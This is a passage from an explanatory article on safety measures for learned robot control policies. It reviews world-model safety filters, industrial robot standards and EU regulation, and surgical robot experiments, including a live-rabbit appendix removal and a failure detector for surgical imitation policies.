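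The reply fails when all the networks make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, demonstrate this with a simulated car that enters a slippery zone and travels 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement stayed low because they all expected the usual speed, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the camera then shows. Their filter assumes that the next prediction could be wrong by up to a distance $q$, which depends on recent errors, and uses the worst value within that distance:

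$$\bar{V}(\hat{z}) = \min_{\|z-\hat{z}\| \le q} V(z)$$

In the slippery zone, the errors grew, $q$ increased, and the filter steered the car away in time. But the filter has to observe an error before it can respond, so it begins each run with the largest permitted $q$. Even so, if a robot pouring tea learns that the cup is full only when it starts to overflow, the correction comes too late. The accompanying theorem bounds how often prediction errors exceed $q$ in runs similar to the calibration runs, but it doesn't bound how often the robot causes harm.

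### What standards and law require

Safety rules for machines require stronger evidence than these experiments provide. ISO 10218:2025, the international standard for industrial robots, requires an emergency stop, which a person triggers, and a protective stop, which a sensor can trigger. For robots that share a space with people, it includes speed and separation monitoring, as in the scanner example, and limits on contact force and pressure.

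The standard also requires safety functions to be safety-rated, meaning reliable to a specified degree. A common requirement is performance level d, which allows on average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. This figure covers only faults in the safety system itself, such as a broken relay. It doesn't include cases where a working scanner fails to detect that a cup is full, so it isn't comparable with a learned detector's rate of missed failures.

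ISO 10218 doesn't cover household robots. Cutting the power is also a poor last step in stopping a robot that has to balance. In 2025, an ISO working group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards had not kept pace with the technology.

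The EU Machinery Regulation, which is legally binding and applies from 20 January 2027, generally requires machines to have an emergency stop that ends the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Where necessary, the stop must also trigger or allow protective movements, which could include lowering a humanoid to the ground. Machines are exempt from this requirement if an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk.

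It also has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Their control systems must not make them act beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. If a safety function relies on machine learning with such behaviour, an independent body has to assess it. It is less clear how this applies to a network that stops changing after training.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a stop that depends on the learned model. Gemini Robotics models can detect people entering the robot's work area and are designed to stop when they do. But the company calls the feature part of its ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice may cover the holes in another.

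Combining safeguards works only if they have different weaknesses. A learned stop may share the policy's camera and its trouble with glare, so a factory would still need a laser scanner, which works without that camera. The learned stop could add protection where the scanner misses someone, such as a person reaching over the top of the area it monitors.

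## Surgery as a test of these safeguards

A surgical robot can't be kept away from people by a laser scanner, as a factory robot can, because it has to work inside the patient's body. Limits on speed and force also help less in surgery, because a slow, gentle cut in the wrong place can do as much damage as a fast one. Hospitals have so far avoided the problem by leaving most decisions to the surgeon. Researchers grade surgical autonomy from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full). *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review, reports that 86 per cent of 49 surgical robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration are at level 1, where they only assist the surgeon. It found no level 4 or 5 system in clinical use. The experiments in this section tested learned policies on silicone models, on organs outside the body and, in one study, on live rabbits.

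### Clipping and cutting pig gallbladders

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon closes a duct and an artery with metal clips and cuts between the clips. US surgeons do this operation about 700,000 times a year, and cutting the wrong duct can injure the patient permanently. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen et al., *Science Robotics*, 2025) trained a robot to do the clipping and cutting on pig gallbladders outside the body.

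Every three seconds, the system's high-level policy takes in recent endoscope images and outputs a task instruction, a corrective instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a correction flag. Its low-level policy turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. It receives the corrective instruction if the flag is on and the task instruction otherwise.

In some training recordings, the operator deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers, then demonstrated how to recover. These recordings include states off the intended path, which ordinary demonstrations lack. The project page, *SRT-H* (2025), reports about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset that closely matches this description, contains about 20 hours of recordings from 34 operations, each divided into 17 tasks. Together, these figures imply that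 an average recording lasts about four seconds and that there are roughly 31 recordings of each task on each organ. The data therefore includes many examples of each movement, but from only 34 organs.

The robot completed the procedure on all eight gallbladders in the test, none of which were in the training data. Nobody corrected its movements, though a person loaded new clips and changed the tools. The procedure has 17 tasks in a row, so a robot that succeeded at each one 99 per cent of the time would complete only about 84 per cent of operations. Recovering from small mistakes therefore matters a great deal. Eight successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31 per cent.

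In videos on the project page, the robot missed a grasp, overshot a target with the clip applier, and aimed a clip at both tubes instead of one. Each time, the high-level policy issued a corrective instruction and the robot tried again. All three mistakes were reversible because the arm could still move away. But scissors can close in less than the three seconds between two high-level decisions, so the robot could cut a duct before the policy had a chance to correct it, and no later instruction could undo the cut.

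In another video, the robot coped with red dye that imitated blood, though its training data contained no such dye. The dye changed only how the scene looked, whereas real bleeding can hide the tubes, and somebody has to stop it.

### Holding a surgeon's thread

A robot can also take on a less dangerous part of an operation. While a surgeon sews a wound, an assistant grasps the loose thread after each stitch, pulls it taut and releases it. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (May 2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained four policies to grasp the thread and pull it taut. They used an inexpensive robot arm, a silicone model of skin and 160 demonstrations. One operator gave all the demonstrations, with a blue surgical drape around the model.

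They then tested each policy 20 times with the drape and 20 times without it, which exposed the table, instruments and other clutter.

| Policy | Successes with the drape | Successes without it | Most common failure without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 10 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Wrong depth (14) |
| Diffusion policy | 13 of 20 | 2 of 20 | No coherent attempt (18) |
| SmolVLA | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | Wrong depth (11) |
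| π0 | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 | Wrong depth (8) |

The thread and the correct movement were the same in both conditions, so only the appearance changed. The scores of the two VLAs, whose pretrained vision-language networks the researchers left unchanged, fell less than those of the two policies trained from scratch. π0's drop from 15 to 10 could be chance, but the diffusion policy's drop from 13 to 2 is too large to be. ACT and the diffusion policy had equal scores without the drape, but their failures would pose different risks beside a patient. A surgeon can easily notice an arm that wanders or repeats a movement, but an arm that moves steadily to the wrong depth may touch the wound before the surgeon notices.

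π0 also worked with a surgeon who sewed five rows of five stitches on the silicone. It handled the thread correctly for 23 of the 25 stitches. The surgeon could nudge the thread by a few millimetres, as with a human assistant, which partly explains why this result is better than the 75 per cent in the stricter test. Both failures came on the fifth stitch of a row, when the gripper was so far off that the surgeon had to put down an instrument and correct it. The position of the stitch and the length of the free thread change along a row, so the fifth may have been less familiar to the policy, but two failures are too few to tell.

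In a later experiment, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SimRetract*, trained π0 entirely in simulation to take over a retractor, a tool that holds a wound open, from a surgeon's hand. To reduce the influence of the background, they blacked out everything in the policy's images except the instrument. On a model abdomen, the robot grasped the retractor in 90 per cent of 50 trials and kept the tissue in place in 78 per cent. When they trained and tested a policy without this mask, its grasping rate fell only from 94 to 88 per cent in simulation but from 90 to 22 per cent on the physical robot, so tests in simulation alone would have greatly understated the effect of the background.

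Surgical policies can also rely on an object's usual place. Sheng, Wang and colleagues recorded about 120 demonstrations of picking up a peg in one area of a silicone liver and 60 in a wider area for *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (2026). ACT succeeded in 9 of 10 trials in the first area but only 2 of 10 in the wider one, where it tended to reach for the first area. A diffusion policy dropped from 10 successes to 1. The researchers' own policy, which uses a network trained to reconstruct depth from the endoscope's two images, succeeded in 8 of 10 trials in the wider area. The training data included the wider area, so checking only whether the demonstrations included a position would not have predicted these failures.

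### Learning to remove an appendix

Operating on a live animal adds breathing, blood and the possibility of lasting harm. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, a preprint from September 2026, Yee, Oh and colleagues trained a diffusion policy to remove a rabbit's appendix with two robot arms. The policy also controlled electrosurgery, which cuts tissue with heat from an electric current. The researchers believe this was the first time a learned policy had controlled electrosurgery in a living animal.

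To provide the demonstrations, a surgeon operated on four live rabbits with ordinary hand-held instruments rather than a robot, while small sensors recorded each instrument's angle, depth and jaw opening. Removing faulty recordings left 849 demonstrations, totaling 135 minutes. For each rabbit, the surgeon rehearsed the cut repeatedly with the current off and divided the appendix only in the final recording. An appendix can be divided only once, so at most four of the 849 demonstrations contain a real cut, and this irreversible step has the least data.

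Yee and colleagues compared 31 policy designs before the live operations. They trained the policies on 533 demonstrations from two rabbit cadavers and ran each design 16 times in a simulator. The instruments enter the body through trocars, narrow tubes in the abdominal wall, and each has to pivot at its trocar without pushing sideways. If an instrument's shaft moved more than 10 mm from its pivot point, the run ended as a trocar violation. A full approach meant lifting the appendix, reaching the right site and closing the jaw on tissue without a violation.

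One comparison varied how many of the final blocks in a pretrained image encoder were retrained, from none to four.

| Blocks retrained | Average prediction error | Trocar violations | Full approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

The prediction error on held-out demonstrations fell at every step, while violations rose from 1 run in 16 to 11, so the policy with the lowest error was the most dangerous of the five. This may be because a heavily retrained encoder fits details of the two cadavers that are useless once the policy's own movements change the view. The researchers chose the policy with the most full approaches, which had one retrained block. They didn't choose based on violations alone, because a robot that never moves has none.

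Sensor delays produced a similar mismatch. The depth readings in the cadaver recordings arrived about a third of a second later than the angle readings. Correcting for this raised the share of simulated runs with a successful lift from 19 to 81 per cent, although prediction error rose slightly, from 0.138 to 0.148. Executing three actions from each chunk before replanning led to violations in 19 per cent of runs, compared with 69 per cent when executing only one.

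The researchers ran each design 16 times in a simulator whose tissue stiffness they hadn't matched to a real specimen, so the exact percentages may not carry over to an animal. But the difference between retraining no blocks and retraining four is too large to be due to chance, and it is strong evidence that a low prediction error doesn't make a surgical policy safe.

### The surgeon's key and five gates

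The policy receives only 0.2 seconds of history, too little to determine how far the operation has progressed, so it needs the current phase as an input: approaching to grasp, lifting, approaching to cut, or cutting. Yee and colleagues trained a second network to predict the phase from endoscope video. With the endoscope used in the live operations, this network agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6 per cent of control steps, about the same as the 25 per cent expected from picking one of the four phases at random.

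The predictor could only move forward through the phases, so a wrong phase could have been dangerous. In an earlier test on a cadaver, it reached the cutting phase within a median of 10.6 seconds and couldn't go back. For the live rabbits, the surgeon set the phase by pressing a key, but the policy still received two timing estimates from the predictor.

Even in the right phase, the policy might call for current at the wrong moment. On held-out recordings, its rate of false activations was 1.9 per cent. During the operations, current could flow only if five conditions, or gates, were met:

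1. The policy's energy output exceeds a threshold.
2. The policy requests energy twice in a row, so a single stray output has no effect.
3. The jaw of the cutting instrument is closed.
4. The system is armed.
5. The operator's interlock permits activation.

A confidently wrong policy would pass gates 1 and 2. Gate 3 prevents an open, energised jaw from burning whatever it touches, but it doesn't check what is inside the jaw. If the instrument had closed on the bowel while the system was armed and the interlock open, all five gates would have allowed the current. The surgeon would have had to notice the mistake and intervene.

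### Four rabbits in one day

On the day of the test, the surgeon placed the instruments in each rabbit, compared their positions with the range in the demonstrations, and then handed control to the policy. The surgeon could take back control at any moment.

| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy completed the operation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Handover measurements within the demonstrated range | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | – |
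| Time under policy control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | – |
| Time with current on | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | – |
| Largest deviation at the trocar | 0.20 mm | 0.21 mm | 0.84 mm | – |

In the first three rabbits, the policy went from the first approach to the final cut without the surgeon touching the instruments. The robot would have stopped if an instrument had deviated more than 5 mm at the trocar, but the policy stayed well below this limit. All the readings above 5 mm that day came while a person was operating the arms remotely. The cutting jaw was closed whenever the current was on. This confirms that gate 3 worked, but it does not show that the policy would have waited for the jaw to close without it.

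During the fourth rabbit's operation, the joints of the robot's left arm were in an awkward position at handover. A separate program that enforces joint limits stopped the arm before the policy could act, and the surgeon completed the operation by hand. The stop was harmless because cutting hadn't started and a surgeon was ready to continue. All four rabbits survived the following week, and the researchers found no visible abnormality.

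Two of the three completed operations began with two of the six handover measurements outside the demonstrated range. A rule requiring all six to be in range would have kept both operations from starting, but two successes are too few to show that such starts are safe. The count also doesn't measure how far outside the range the measurements were. Even when all six are in range, their combination may not appear in any demonstration.

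The experiment shows that a policy trained on hand-held instruments can complete this operation in a living animal when a surgeon sets the phase. That is an advance over tests on organs outside the body, but it is very weak evidence of reliability. The policy was in control for about 66 seconds in total, and three completions in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from 30 to 95 per cent. No animal was visibly harmed in the three runs under policy control, but the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of such harm is still 63 per cent.

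All four operations also took place on the same day, so they are little evidence of how the policy would perform with other equipment, with other surgeons or on an inflamed human appendix. Yee and colleagues conclude that a policy for live tissue must train on live tissue, but they didn't test a policy trained only on cadavers in a live animal, so their data support this only indirectly. Extra training on cadavers lowered the prediction error when live recordings were scarce but made little difference when the training included half or all of the live recordings.

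### An alarm for surgical policies

None of these robots had a runtime detector that could warn the surgeon of a failing policy. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents such a detector, FoMo-FD. It learns from successful demonstrations how the camera view normally changes after a given series of commands.

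FoMo-FD uses flow matching, but for images instead of actions. Given four recent images and the next four commands, a network learns a flow that carries random noise to the features of the image that should follow. During the task, the detector runs this flow backwards, from the image that actually followed to a point $\hat\epsilon$ in the noise. An expected image leads back to ordinary noise, while an unexpected one leads to a point far from the centre. The score is

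$$r = \left\|\frac{\hat{\epsilon}}{\sigma}\right\|^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. A conformal threshold from 19 successful runs per task determines when the score triggers an alarm.

The researchers tested FoMo-FD on ACT policies for four tasks. Two tasks, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, were simulated. A physical surgical robot performed the other two, pulling back synthetic tissue and inserting a small tube. The test included 80 successful runs and 320 failed ones. The researchers induced 230 of the failures, and the other 90 arose naturally. They compared FoMo-FD with several of the methods described earlier.

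| Detector | Camera | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoMo-FD | Wrist | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| FoMo-FD without the commands | Wrist | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| logpZO | Wrist | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Random network distillation | Wrist | 42.2% | 2.5% |
| Disagreement among three policies | Both | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| Entropy of sampled actions | Both | 29.4% | 0% |
| Vision-language model | Wrist | 17.8% | 16.2% |
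| FoMo-FD | Fixed | 46.2% | 0% |

With the wrist camera, FoMo-FD missed 14 of the 320 failures, and 11 of those 14 were among the 90 natural ones. It therefore detected 87.8 per cent of natural failures, compared with 98.7 per cent of induced ones. The natural rate is probably the better guide to what a surgeon could expect on similar tasks.

The camera is a larger concern. Sheng and colleagues point out that surgeons rarely use wrist cameras because an instrument carrying one doesn't fit through a trocar. FoMo-FD missed more than half the failures when it used a fixed view of the workspace. An endoscope can be closer to the tissue than this camera was, so FoMo-FD could detect more failures with one, but these tests don't show that it would.

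On average, the alarm with the wrist camera came 0.98 seconds after the failure began. The delay was only 0.07 seconds when the gripper lost hold of the tissue, but 3.44 seconds when the needle started in an unfamiliar place. At 50 mm per second, the speed limit of the robot arms in the rabbit study, an instrument could travel almost 5 cm in 0.98 seconds, before the surgeon had started to respond.

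Calibration would be difficult in live animals. A 5 per cent limit on false alarms requires at least 19 successful runs. The three successful rabbit operations could support a limit of 25 per cent at best, and even that would apply only to similar operations. Huang and colleagues add that their demonstrations came from one operator and that FoMo-FD doesn't help the robot recover.

### Failures and the safeguards against them

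The table lists the main failures in these studies, the safeguard that caught each one, and what was missing or would still be needed in an operation on a patient.

| Failure or fault | What caught it | What a patient would still need |
|---|---|---|
| SRT-H aimed a clip at both tubes | A corrective instruction from the high-level policy | A check that is always complete before the clip closes |
| The gripper missed the thread on the fifth stitch | The surgeon, who put down an instrument | An earlier warning, so that the surgeon isn't interrupted mid-stitch |
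| Policies failed without the blue drape | Nothing during the run | Tests in the actual operating room, an image-based detector and a force limit |
| The phase predictor was wrong on most steps | The surgeon, who set the phase | A predictor tested with the same endoscope, or a surgeon who keeps this task |
| The left arm started in an awkward configuration | The joint-limit program, then the surgeon | A check of the joints before handover |
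| Two rabbit operations began outside the demonstrated range | The handover check measured this but didn't prevent the start | A tested rule for when to refuse control |
| Policies with lower prediction error pushed against the trocar | Simulated runs before the live operations | An independent limit at the trocar, as in the rabbit study |
| FoMo-FD missed 14 failures | Nothing in the test | A surgeon who watches even when there is no alarm |

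A surgeon's ability to take over is least useful once the current is on. The current flowed for only 3.0 to 4.6 seconds per rabbit, and drivers in the studies described earlier needed an average of about 2.7 seconds to take control of a car. A surgeon who is already watching may react faster, but part of the cut would already be made. The surgeon has a better opportunity to intervene at the operator's interlock, if it has to be released separately for each cut after the surgeon checks which tissue is in the jaw.
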